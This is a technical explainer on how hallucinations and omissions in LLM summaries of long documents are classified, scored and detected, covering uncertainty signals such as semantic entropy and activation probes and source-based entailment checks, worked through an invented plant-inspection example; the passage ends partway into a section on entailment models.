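# Uncertainty signals and hallucination detectors on long-document summaries: which errors they catch and how to audit them

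## Errors in long summaries and how detectors are scored

Most automatic summarisation systems now use a large language model (LLM), a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. People use LLMs to summarise patient records, interview transcripts, court judgments and government reports. The summaries are fluent and mostly accurate, but some of their statements are wrong. Researchers call a statement that the source document contradicts or does not support a hallucination. An omission is something important in the source that the summary leaves out. Checking a summary by hand means going back to the long document it was meant to replace, so researchers have built tools that flag suspect statements automatically. How well these tools work depends heavily on the kind of error.

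### How a model summarises a long document

The simplest method is to give the model the whole document and ask for a summary in one pass. This works as long as the document fits in the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. *sui-1* (Droste, Harries and colleagues, 2026) describes a summariser for fields such as government and law that handles up to 100,000 tokens in one pass, more than enough for an 80-page report. The US federal court files used in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) average about 156,000 tokens, but the Llama 3.1 models tested accept 128,000. The one-pass baseline cut the input at that limit, so the model never received part of an average-length file.

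The alternative is to split the document into chunks and work through them. *BooookScore* (2023), a study of book summaries, describes two methods. In hierarchical merging, the model summarises each chunk separately, then repeatedly merges neighbouring summaries until one remains. In incremental updating, the model keeps one running summary and revises and compresses it after each chunk. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) gives a chunk size of 2,048 tokens as an example, while Ou and Lapata used about 8,000, so the average court file came to roughly twenty chunks.

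Both ways of summarizing in pieces introduce errors. When a key fact spans two chunks, neither chunk contains all of it (*Automated Summarization of Financial News Using Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2026). Merging adds another problem because the later steps work from the intermediate summaries instead of the document. If the model misreads a figure in the first round, the second round no longer has the correct one. Ou and Lapata warn that repeated merging can amplify hallucinations in this way. Their summaries became more faithful when they included passages from the original document in the merging steps.

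Even a good summary of several hundred words contains dozens of names, figures and verbs, and the model can get any one of them wrong without affecting the rest. In one collection compared in *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency* (Zhong and Litman, 2025), the sources were about 7,500 words long and the machine-written summaries averaged 19 sentences and 388 words. One false clause in such a summary leaves 18 of the 19 sentences (about 95%) intact, but the reader may act on that clause.

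In an invented example, inspectors write an 80-page report on an industrial plant. They record that 14 of 212 valves failed, that they found a leak on 3 March, that the operator did not notify the regulator, and that they established no cause. They also make a safety recommendation. A model summarizes most of the report correctly, but it changes the number of failed valves to 41 and the date of the leak to 3 May. It also writes that the operator "notified the regulator" and that the leak was "caused by the new pump", and it omits the safety recommendation.

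### Types of error

In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) had crowd workers label 2,250 machine-written news summaries sentence by sentence. Their typology, which much later work builds on, distinguishes errors inside a single statement (a wrong verb, participant, place or time), errors in the links between statements, and content that a reader cannot verify in the article. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, a study from the bank BNY, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) use ten error types for financial summaries, including flipped negations, invented causes and dropped qualifiers. The table merges the two schemes and adds omission. Its vaccine examples come from Pagnoni and colleagues, whose source text reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019.

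| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | The person, organisation, place or thing | The FDA approved a COVID-19 vaccine in 2019 (it was the Ebola vaccine) |
| Number | A quantity, amount or percentage | 41 failed valves (14) |
| Calendar date | The day, month or year | 3 May (3 March) |
| Order of events | The sequence | Human trials come before the sequencing of the virus (after it) |
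| Negation | A "not" disappears or appears | The operator "notified the regulator" (did not) |
| Relation or action | The verb, or how two things are related | The FDA rejected the vaccine (approved it) |
| Cause | A causal link that the source lacks or denies | "Caused by the new pump" (no cause established) |
| Unsupported addition | Content with no basis in the source | China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine (no mention) |
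| Lost qualification | A hedge, condition or limit disappears | A firm "will acquire" another ("may acquire") |
| Omission | Important content is missing | No safety recommendation |

Order, negation, action, cause and degree of certainty are non-entity content, meaning content other than names, places, numbers and dates.

Lost qualifications are easy to overlook because every remaining word may appear in the source. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models from 2023 to early 2025 with the original scientific texts. They looked for three shifts: from a quantified result to a blanket claim ("parental warmth is protective"), from past tense to present, and from a description to a recommendation. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases. For full medical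 articles, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in experts' summaries. Instructing the models to avoid inaccuracies made overgeneralisation more likely.

A hallucination can contradict the source or add something the source doesn't support. "41 valves" contradicts the inspection report. A sentence about staff training would be an unsupported addition, because the report doesn't mention training. "Caused by the new pump" is close to the border between the two. It conflicts with the inspectors' statement that they established no cause, but if they had written nothing about causes, it would be an unsupported addition.

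Many studies use a different distinction, between intrinsic and extrinsic errors, that is easy to confuse with this one. *BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022) defines an intrinsic error as one that reuses information from the source and an extrinsic error as one that brings in information the source lacks. One of its articles mentions drugs worth $105 million and, elsewhere, 250 kilograms of cocaine, so a summary with "$250 million" contains an intrinsic error. By the same rule, "212 valves failed" would be intrinsic and "41 valves failed" extrinsic, although both contradict the inspection report. A detector's score on extrinsic errors therefore can't be taken as its score on unsupported additions.

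The labels for individual types also differ, and "temporal" is the easiest to misread. In *LongNovel* (2026), a test set of novel summaries, a temporal error means only that events are in the wrong order. In *CliniCIRCA* (2026), a system that builds patient histories from clinical notes, it means a wrong day, month or year, or a date more precise than the note supports. Pawar and colleagues count both wrong order and wrong dates as "temporal confusion", but they also list dates under numerical errors, so a wrong date fits two of their types. Pagnoni and colleagues put a wrong date in the same class as a wrong location, which they call "circumstance" errors, and put wrong order in the same class as a wrong cause.

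Studies also classify other types of error differently. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) lists four earlier works that treat negation as a separate type, and the typology of Pagnoni and colleagues is not among them. Ma and colleagues treat a wrong quantity as an entity error, but their annotators often labeled it a circumstance error. Before comparing two studies' results on "temporal" or "entity" errors, a reader has to check which errors each study counted under that label.

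### Two kinds of tool

An uncertainty signal is a score computed from the writing model's probabilities, repeated outputs or internal states, without checking the source. If the model writes the valve sentence ten times and gives a mix of 41, 14 and 44, the disagreement is a warning. But if it writes 41 every time with high probability, the signal stays low even though 41 is wrong.

A source-based detector compares the summary with the source and scores whether the source supports it. Some of these detectors are small specialised models, and others are LLM judges, which are language models prompted to decide whether a claim has support. Such a detector can catch a confident "41" if it finds the right page and interprets it correctly. Pawar and colleagues study uncertainty signals for settings where no trusted reference exists, but a summary's source is normally available, so an organisation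 can use either kind of tool or both. Neither kind will detect the missing safety recommendation if it checks only the claims in the summary, because there is no claim to score. Finding omissions requires a check that starts from the source.

Embeddings recur in both kinds of tool. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Programs usually compare two lists s and d by cosine similarity, s·d / (‖s‖‖d‖), which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Two sentences on the same subject can score close to 1 even if they contradict each other.

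One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "14 of 212 valves failed" entails "some valves failed", contradicts "41 of 212 valves failed", and neither entails nor contradicts "the valves were old". An entailment model estimates how likely each relation is, and a detector can treat a low probability of entailment as a sign of error.

### Scoring a detector

The first step in scoring is to choose whether to count errors by claim, sentence or whole summary. A claim is one statement that a reader can check by itself. The sentence "The operator notified the regulator of the leak, which was caused by the new pump" contains at least two false claims, but they count as one error at sentence level. At summary level, all the errors in the text count as one.

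Sentence-level judgments can also be combined into a verdict on the summary in two ways. Under the strict rule, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. Averaging gives partial credit, so a three-sentence summary with one bad sentence scores 0.67 instead of 0. Most test sets assume the strict rule, but Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, found that their human labels often behave more like averages. They examined summaries that humans had labelled faithful but in which all five of their LLM judges had flagged a sentence. A manual review of up to 25 such summaries per test set confirmed between 50% and 89% of the flagged sentences as real errors. With labels like these, a detector that correctly finds the one false clause in a summary is scored as having raised a false alarm.

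Suppose a set of summaries contains 100 claims, 20 wrong and 80 correct, and a detector flags 15 of the wrong claims and 8 of the correct ones.

| Measure | Definition | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of errors that the detector flags | 15 of 20 = 75% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of correct claims that it flags | 8 of 80 = 10% |
| Precision | Share of flags that mark a real error | 15 of 23 = 65% |
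| Balanced accuracy | Average of recall and the share of correct claims left unflagged | (75% + 90%) / 2 = 82.5% |

Balanced accuracy is used because plain accuracy can be high even for a detector that catches no errors. A detector that flags nothing is right about 80 of these 100 claims, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. Precision depends on how rare errors are. If 40 of 1,000 claims were wrong, the earlier detector, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, would raise 30 correct flags and 96 false ones, and its precision would drop to 24%. Reviewers' time is limited, so Pawar and colleagues report recall at fixed false-alarm rates between 1% and 15%.

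All four measures need a threshold, the score above which the detector raises a flag, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen correct item, so random guessing gives 0.5. Suppose two errors score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct claims score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The error scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

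A high AUROC does not guarantee useful flags. On one collection of long-document summaries, Zhong and Litman measured an AUROC of 0.88 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.55 for MiniCheck, a specialised fact-checking model. They averaged the sentence scores and set the threshold at 0.5, while the human labels followed the strict rule. That mismatch probably explains much of the gap, since one bad sentence among fifteen barely changes the average.

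Cohen's kappa measures how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce. If two reviewers each mark 20 of 100 claims as wrong, they would agree on 68% by chance (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). If they actually give the same verdict on 90, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.69. Pagnoni and colleagues found a kappa of 0.86 between the majority verdict of their crowd workers and an expert. The workers agreed much less on the type of error. On sentences that all three workers had judged wrong, a version of kappa for several labellers was 0.39, so any recall figure by error type depends on rather unreliable labels.

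### What an overall score can hide

Suppose the 20 errors above are ten wrong numbers, five wrong dates and five flipped negations, and the 15 that the detector catches are the numbers and dates. Overall recall is 75%, but recall for negations is zero. This failure would also be hard to see from AUROC. If the wrong numbers and dates score higher than every correct claim and the negations score no better than chance, AUROC is still 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. Overall recall also depends on the mix of errors. If only one of the 20 errors were a negation and the rest were wrong numbers or dates, the same detector would have a recall of 95%.

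Real summaries contain some types of error more often than others. *Faithful by Design* (2026) rated summaries of clinical trials from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The summaries averaged 2.73 for their handling of statistics but 1.55 for unsupported claims. A detector's overall recall on such summaries would mostly reflect how well it finds unsupported claims.

*LongNovel* shows the same effect in a real model. GPT-5.2-chat, an OpenAI model since superseded, classified summaries as faithful or hallucinated with a balanced accuracy between 0.74 and 0.81, depending on the length of the novel. Its recall was 83% for wrong numbers and 36% for scrambled order. The accuracy and recall figures are compatible because a summary can contain several errors, and the model gets credit for the whole summary if it finds one. In the inspection summary, a detector that noticed the 41 valves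 would get full credit even if it missed "notified the regulator".

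## Uncertainty signals taken from the model that writes the summary

At each position in a summary, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program chooses one token. Of the three families of uncertainty signals, one uses these probabilities, another uses several outputs for the same source, and the third uses the model's internal states, which are the numbers it computes between input and output. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) adds a fourth group, in which the model rates its own answer.

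| | Token probabilities | Repeated outputs | Internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The probability of each token in the summary, sometimes with those of its rivals | Several more outputs for the same source | Activations or attention weights for each token |
| Computation | An average, maximum or entropy | Agreement in meaning | Usually a small classifier trained on labelled errors |
| Result | A score per token or claim | A score per claim or question | A score per token or span |
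| Access | An API that returns probabilities | Text alone | The model's weights |
| Extra cost | Almost none | The extra outputs and many comparisons | Labels and training, then very little |

Commercial APIs return text and sometimes token probabilities, but usually not internal states. An organisation that buys its summaries from such a service can therefore use repeated outputs and perhaps token probabilities.

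### Token probabilities

Let pₜ be the probability that the model gave to the token at position t, given the source and the summary so far. The likelihood of a passage of n tokens is the product of these probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

log-likelihood = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ

Long passages get a low likelihood just because they are long. A 500-token summary in which every token has a probability of 0.95 has a likelihood of about 7 in a trillion. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging over the tokens:

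perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n)

It equals 1 if every token had a probability of 1, and it rises as the tokens become less probable.

Both measures use only the tokens that the model wrote. Token entropy also takes in the alternatives:

Hₜ = −Σ qₜ(v) log qₜ(v)

Here qₜ(v) is the probability of candidate v at position t, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Entropy is zero when one candidate has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

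In the inspection example, suppose the model writes a 12-token sentence about the valves, giving the token "41" a probability of 0.40 and each of the other 11 tokens a probability of 0.95. (The probabilities in this section's inspection examples are invented.) The mean of −log pₜ over the sentence is 0.12 and the maximum is 0.92. Both would be 0.05 if every token had a probability of 0.95. A claim score based on the maximum therefore reflects the doubtful number much more strongly than one based on the mean. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) uses the maximum over a span because an error may be confined to a few tokens. In "born in 2002", for example, perhaps only the last two digits are wrong. The drawback is that a long claim has more chances to contain one improbable but harmless word.

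Entropy and the probability of the chosen token can disagree. If the candidates at the position of "41" are 41 (0.40), 14 (0.40) and 44 (0.20), the entropy is 1.05 nats, and both measures indicate uncertainty. If the model instead gives the correct number, 14, a probability of 0.95 and 41 only 0.05, random sampling can still pick 41. The entropy is then only 0.20 nats because nearly all the probability is on 14, but −log pₜ is 3.0, so only the probability of the chosen token indicates the error.

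The lost "not" is harder to score because a missing word has no token. Any signal must come from the point where the model could have continued the sentence differently. After "The operator", the candidates might be "did" (0.55), "notified" (0.35) and "failed" (0.10). Once the model has written "notified", "the regulator" is easy to predict, so the uncertainty appears at a single token. A correct sentence can produce much the same signal there. If the model splits its probability between "did not notify" and "failed to notify", the entropy is high even though both versions are right.

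Many APIs return probabilities for only a few candidate tokens at each position. Pawar and colleagues rescale these probabilities to add up to 1 and compute a "top-k" entropy from them. They then average this entropy over ten sampled outputs and add the variance of the outputs' mean log-probabilities. GPT-5.4 returned only one candidate at each position, so its top-k entropy was always zero and its score was just the variance.

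### Probabilities with and without the source

A token can be probable because the source supports it or because it would be probable in any text of that kind. Pointwise mutual information separates the two by comparing pₜ with rₜ, the probability of the same token when the model has the summary so far but not the source:

PMIₜ = log pₜ − log rₜ

A positive value means that the source made the token more likely. van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, used this comparison to steer a summariser as it wrote. In their preliminary analysis, entropy was on average higher at the first token of a hallucination than at correct tokens. They suspected that an uncertain model gives too much probability to text that was frequent in its training data. Their program scored each candidate token by its log-probability, and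 subtracted λ log rₜ whenever token entropy reached a threshold τ, with λ setting the strength of the correction.

Kang and colleagues give a version that scores finished text:

uncertainty = −(1/n) Σ log pₜ + (λ/n) Σ log rₜ

The second sum includes only tokens whose entropy exceeds τ. A token adds more to the total if it was improbable given the source or would have been probable without it.

The comparison gives opposite results for the two errors in the inspection summary. Reports about leaks often mention that someone notified the regulator, so "notified" might have a probability of 0.60 without the source and 0.35 with it. Its PMI is then −0.54, which is a warning. The number 41 might have a probability of 0.01 without the source and 0.40 with it, for a PMI of 3.7. The source made 41 more likely, perhaps because the model transposed the digits of 14. PMI can therefore reveal content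 that the model added because it is common in similar texts, but it can also make a misread figure look well supported.

The method requires one extra pass over the summary, without the long document. Van der Poel and colleagues trained a separate language model for rₜ, but a current LLM can supply both probabilities if it can score a given text. An API that reports probabilities only for newly generated tokens is not enough.

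### Semantic entropy

Running the model several times on the same input shows whether its output changes. Counting different wordings would exaggerate the disagreement, because the same fact can be worded in many ways. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore measure variation in meaning. In one of their examples, a model answering a medical question about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D, even with identical instructions.

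The procedure starts by sampling several answers, ten in most of their experiments, with enough randomness for them to differ. An entailment model or an LLM then compares the answers. Two answers go into the same cluster if each entails the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together as answers to a question about the capital of France. The last step computes the entropy of the clusters:

SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

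P(c) is the total probability of the answers in cluster c, rescaled so that the values for all clusters add up to 1. If the API returns no probabilities, P(c) is the share of samples in the cluster.

Suppose the model states the number of failed valves ten times, and seven answers say 41, two say 14 and one says 44. The semantic entropy is

−(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

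If all ten sampled answers are 41, the entropy is −(1 × log 1) = 0. Entropy is highest when all ten answers have different meanings, at log 10, or 2.30.

The score describes the question rather than the particular answer in the summary. If the model answered 14 seven times, 41 twice and 44 once, the score would still be 0.80, even though the most common answer would now be correct. Semantic entropy indicates that the valve count needs checking, but a reviewer still has to find out which number is right.

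Ten samples can also miss possible answers. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that the version based on sample shares underestimates entropy on average. They borrow a correction from ecology, where researchers use the number of species a survey recorded only once to estimate how many it missed. With N samples and K clusters, f of which contain only one answer, the estimated number of meanings is KN / (N − f). For the 7–2–1 split, this is 3 × 10 / 9, or about 3.3. If all ten answers agree, the estimate is 1, so the correction doesn't help with an error repeated in every sample.

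The result depends on how finely the comparison separates meanings. Farquhar and colleagues describe a case in which some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. Their method put these in different clusters and reported uncertainty, although the answers were compatible. Embeddings can instead group answers that contradict each other. Pawar and colleagues cluster answers whose cosine similarity passes a threshold, which they set between 0.80 and 0.95 depending on the dataset. "The operator notified the regulator" and "The operator did not notify the regulator" share nearly all their words. If their similarity is above the threshold, they form one cluster, and the entropy is zero even when half the samples contradict the other half. Two-way entailment would separate them if the entailment model handles the negation correctly.

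### Scoring a long summary claim by claim

Semantic entropy suits an answer that makes one statement. Two summaries of an 80-page report will almost never entail each other, because each includes something the other leaves out. Ten faithful summaries could form ten clusters and reach the maximum entropy of 2.30 nats. Resampling one sentence at a time doesn't solve the problem. Farquhar and colleagues noticed this with biographies, where one new sentence might describe the person's family and the next their profession. The model was uncertain about which fact to give next, even though the facts themselves could all be right.

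Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, describe a common procedure for long texts. An LLM splits the output into claims, a program scores each claim against further outputs from the same prompt, and a final step combines the scores if the user wants one figure for the whole text. Their simplest claim score is the average probability that another output entails the claim:

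consistency(s) = (1/m) Σ P(yⱼ entails s)

Here, s is the claim and y₁ to yₘ are the other outputs. *IUQ* (2026) counts the share of outputs that entail the claim, then adjusts the score for unfaithful claims earlier in the same text. In tests on five models, Bouchard and colleagues found that the simple score matched or beat more complicated ones, and that using more than five extra outputs brought little gain. Those tests used biographies and factual questions that the models answered from memory. Summarisation differs because an output may leave out a true claim in favour of other content.

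Suppose a summary says that 41 valves failed. Of ten further summaries, three give the same number, one gives 14 and six don't mention it. An ideal entailment model would give the claim a consistency of 0.3, which suggests a serious problem, although most of the shortfall comes from the six summaries that omit the number. Bouchard and colleagues also test a score that averages the probability of no contradiction. Here it would be 0.9, because the omissions count in the claim's favour and the one contradiction lowers the score by only 0.1. A third variant divides the probability of entailment by the combined probability of entailment and contradiction. It is meant to ignore summaries that omit the claim, but for those summaries both probabilities are close to zero and the ratio can be almost anything. Plain entailment did best of the three in the memory-based tests, but that ranking may not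 carry over to summaries, where a missing claim is weaker evidence of an error.

Asking questions about each claim avoids the problem of silence. In the method of Farquhar and colleagues, an LLM turns each claim into questions, the original model answers each question three more times, and the program averages the semantic entropy over the questions. For a summary, the source would stay in the prompt. "How many valves failed?" has one right answer, so it is a good test of the 41. The lost "not" is harder to test. "Whom did the operator notify?" implies that the operator notified someone, so every answer might repeat the error. "Did the operator notify the regulator?" is neutral, but Bouchard and colleagues warn that such questions contain the answer they are meant to test. They also found that many small claims have no good question. For example, asking for the comedian Katherine Ryan's profession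 is a poor test of "Katherine Ryan was an actor", since several other answers are equally correct.

The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. Bouchard and colleagues found about five claims per sentence, so a 19-sentence summary would have about 95. With five further summaries, the simple score would need 475 entailment checks. A method that also splits the other summaries into claims, and compares each claim in the original with every claim in the others, would need about 45,000. The question method asks one question per claim and generates six answers to each, so it would need 665 model calls, 570 of which would include the long source.

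A single score for the whole summary hides most of this detail. If 94 claims have a consistency of 0.95 and one has 0.30, the mean is still 0.94, while the minimum is 0.30. Bouchard and colleagues found that the mean tracked a text's overall accuracy better, but they suggest the minimum for high-risk uses, where any unsupported claim matters. They also tested a system that deletes low-scoring claims and rewrites the text from the rest. It raised accuracy, but they caution that the cleaned text can look more reliable than it is. In a summary, deleting a correct but low-scoring claim can also cause an omission.

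### Graded similarity and CoCoA

Clustering treats two answers as either the same or different. Graded methods give each pair a similarity gᵢⱼ between 0 and 1 instead. The degree-matrix score is one minus the average similarity over all pairs, including each answer with itself:

U = 1 − (1/M²) Σ gᵢⱼ

Suppose M = 10 answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1, with a similarity of 1 within groups and 0 between them. The similarities add up to 49 + 4 + 1 = 54, so U is 1 − 54/100 = 0.46. If answers that differ only in a number, such as "41 valves failed" and "14 valves failed", instead get a similarity of 0.95, U falls to 0.02. A graded score avoids sudden jumps at a threshold, but it can also barely register a small change in wording that greatly changes the meaning. Other measures, such as kernel language entropy, compute an entropy from the whole table of similarities, so they also depend on the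 quality of those similarities.

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, combine repeated outputs with token probabilities. They observed that a model can give very different probabilities to answers with the same meaning, so averaging probabilities across samples adds noise. Their score stays with the output that the reader will receive:

CoCoA = u × (1/M) Σ (1 − sᵢ)

The first factor, u, is the token uncertainty of that output, such as its negative log-likelihood or the average per token. The second factor is the output's average dissimilarity to M samples, where sᵢ is its similarity to sample i. Pawar and colleagues test both choices of u and compute similarity from embeddings.

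For the valve sentence, u was 0.12 per token. If seven of ten samples also contain 41, and the similarity is 1 for them and 0 for the others, the score is 0.12 × 0.3 = 0.036. If the summary had contained 14 with the same token uncertainty, only two samples would agree, and the score would be 0.096. Unlike semantic entropy, CoCoA depends on which answer the summary contains. This is a disadvantage here, because the correct minority answer, 14, gets a higher uncertainty score than the common error, 41.

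Because the two factors are multiplied, a value near zero in either one also pulls the whole score down. If ten samples all agree on 41, the CoCoA score is zero, however improbable the token was. Vashurin and colleagues tried adding the two factors instead and found that multiplying worked better. Their summarisation test used XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. For a summary of several hundred words, the second factor would mostly reflect differences in what each output included, unless a program first split the text into claims.

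### Probes on hidden activations

A model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. These lists are its hidden activations, or hidden states. A probe is a small classifier that takes them as input and estimates whether the token belongs to an error. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum followed by a function that converts the result into a probability:

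P(error at token t) = σ(w·hₜ + b)

Here hₜ is the list of activations for the token, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

To train their probes, Obeso and colleagues had models write long answers full of names, dates and citations. Another LLM then searched the web and labelled each of these items as supported or not. Training adjusted w and b to bring the probe's scores closer to the labels, first at every token and later mainly at the highest-scoring token in each item. The language model stayed unchanged, although for a stronger version of the probe they also trained small additions to the model's layers. Once trained, the simple probe needs no sampling and adds almost no computation, because it uses activations the model already computes as it writes.

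Labels take the most effort to produce, and they limit what the probe can learn. Obeso and colleagues' labelling system found 80.6% of the errors they had planted in test passages and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged items. They built the probe to detect invented names, dates and similar items, which they checked against facts on the web. Wrong relations between real entities and contradictions of a supplied document are outside its main target. For example, "The operator notified the regulator" names two real parties, so it may contain no token that the labelling system would have marked, even if the claim is false. The number 41 is the kind of item the probe targets, but the web may have no information on how many valves failed at this plant.

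Probes for summaries therefore need labels that come from the source. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) trained probes on more than 15,000 texts (summaries, dialogue and descriptions of data) labelled for hallucinations, some natural and some artificial. Such a probe could in principle learn to mark both the 41 and "notified" if its training labels include enough errors of both kinds. Semantic entropy probes need no human labels. According to Kang and colleagues, they learn to predict from one hidden state whether semantic entropy would be high or low. They need no sampling at run time, but the semantic entropy they are trained to predict is still zero for errors that the model repeats every time.

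Some recent probes use a separate open model that reads the finished text, so they work even when the writing model is available only through an API. *Grounding Probes* (2026) applies this approach to answers based on retrieved documents, and its results are weakest on summarisation. Each probe works with only one reading model, one layer and one numerical precision. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) applies the approach to individual tokens and marks where a hallucination begins and continues. These methods fall between the two kinds of tool because they use hidden activations, but take them from the reading model and so don't measure the writing model's uncertainty.

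### Attention to the source

Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes when a model computes the next one. A model has many attention heads, each with its own set of weights. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, start from the idea that a model is more likely to hallucinate when it attends to its own recent text instead of the source. For every head and every new token they compute

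lookback ratio = A(source) / (A(source) + A(new))

where A(source) is the average weight on a source token and A(new) is the average weight on a token of the summary so far. *LEMON* (2026) describes the same ratio and treats a low value as a possible sign of hallucination. Chuang and colleagues average each head's ratios over a span and give the resulting list to a linear classifier, which they train on labelled examples.

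The ratio depends on the length of the source because it uses averages per token. Suppose a head puts 80% of its weight on the source and 20% on the 200 summary tokens written so far. With a source of 1,000 tokens, the ratio is 0.44. With 100,000 tokens, each source token gets a hundredth as much weight, and the ratio drops to 0.008, although the head still puts 80% of its weight there. A classifier trained on short articles may therefore misjudge long reports. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) reports that Lookback Lens seemed to struggle with longer inputs, including summarisation, and suggests that its reliance on attention to the input may be a reason.

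Kang and colleagues describe RAUQ, an attention method that needs no trained classifier. It combines each token's probability with the confidence score of the token before it, weighted by the attention between them, so an uncertain token can lower the confidence scores of the tokens that follow.

Attention can show where the model took information from, but not whether it reported that information correctly. The model can attend strongly to "14 of 212 valves failed" and still write 41, or attend to "did not notify" and drop the negation, and the attention signal won't reveal the error. *AgenticSum* (2026), a system for clinical summaries, addresses this by averaging attention to the source over each sentence, then adding a source-based check that uses a model to assess whether the source supports the content. Attention alone is more likely to catch the inspection summary's "caused by the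 new pump", since no passage in the source establishes the cause.

### Confident errors and uncertain wording

Uncertainty signals can flag correct statements and miss errors that the model makes confidently. Farquhar and colleagues limit their method to what they call confabulations, errors that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They say the method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong. Suppose the inspection report also says the operator replaced 41 valves the year before, and the model confuses the two figures. It may give 41 a probability of 0.99 and repeat it in all ten samples. Token entropy is then close to zero, semantic entropy is exactly zero, and attention to the source may be high. A probe might detect the error, but only if it learned in training to recognise this kind of confusion.

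Summarising in pieces can create the same false confidence. Once an intermediate summary contains the figure 41, the merging step should copy it, so the model may write 41 with high probability every time. Sampling the final step again would repeat the error. To detect the uncertainty in the first step, a check would have to record the signals from that step or rerun the whole chain from the original chunks.

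These signals can also raise false alarms when the model has several correct ways to write something. It may write that 14 valves failed in one sample and that about 7% failed in another. Both statements are correct, but neither entails the other unless the comparison includes the total of 212 valves, so semantic entropy can rise. Token entropy also rises at the start of a sentence, where the model could begin with the inspectors, the plant or the date.

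Combining signals helps when one fails but another is still informative. Pawar and colleagues use semantic entropy when the samples form several clusters, and switch to a classifier on token probabilities when they form only one. They also train a classifier that always uses both semantic entropy and token probabilities. Either method can catch a wrong number, such as 41, that appears in every sample but has a low probability each time.

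## Detectors that compare the summary with its source

A source-based detector can catch an error that the writing model repeats in every sample, such as the 41 failed valves, because the inspection report contains the sentence "14 of 212 valves failed". The main obstacle is the length of the source. Detectors built on BERT, an older type of language model, accept at most 512 tokens, as Liu, Halder and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection*. That is about one page, while an 80-page report might have 50,000.

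Cutting the source off at a detector's input limit works badly. In *Fast and Faithful*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) planted errors in responses based on documents of about 17,500 tokens. A detector limited to 8,000 tokens lost part of the document in 95% of cases and found 6% of the errors. Their own detector, which accepts 32,000 tokens, found 55%.

### Retrieving passages and combining scores

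The usual alternative is to retrieve a few relevant passages for each statement. Bishop, Xie and Ananiadou (2023) introduced a method of this kind in *LongDocFACTScore*, and Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) give a general version in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*:

1. Split the summary into sentences s₁ to sₘ, or into smaller claims, and the source into sentences d₁ to dₙ.
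2. Compute an embedding for every sentence and the cosine similarity between each sⱼ and each dᵢ.
3. Keep the K source sentences most similar to sⱼ.
4. Widen each one into a passage by adding the w sentences before it and the w sentences after it.
5. Score how well each passage supports sⱼ and keep the highest score.
6. Combine the sentence scores into one score for the summary.

If pⱼₖ is the k-th passage for sentence sⱼ, and M is the model that scores support, the last two steps are

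score(sⱼ) = max over k of M(pⱼₖ, sⱼ)

summary score = (1/m) Σ score(sⱼ), or min over j of score(sⱼ)

Bishop and colleagues used K = 3 and w = 1. If the inspection report has 2,400 sentences and the summary has 19, scoring every pair would take 45,600 checks. Retrieving three passages for each summary sentence reduces that to 57.

Taking the maximum makes sense because one passage is enough to support a claim. "14 valves failed" can be correct even if most of the report is about something else.

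### Entailment models

Entailment models take a pair of texts and estimate the probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Their training examples are short, with the first text averaging only 16 to 80 tokens in widely used training sets, according to Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini (2024) in *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks*.

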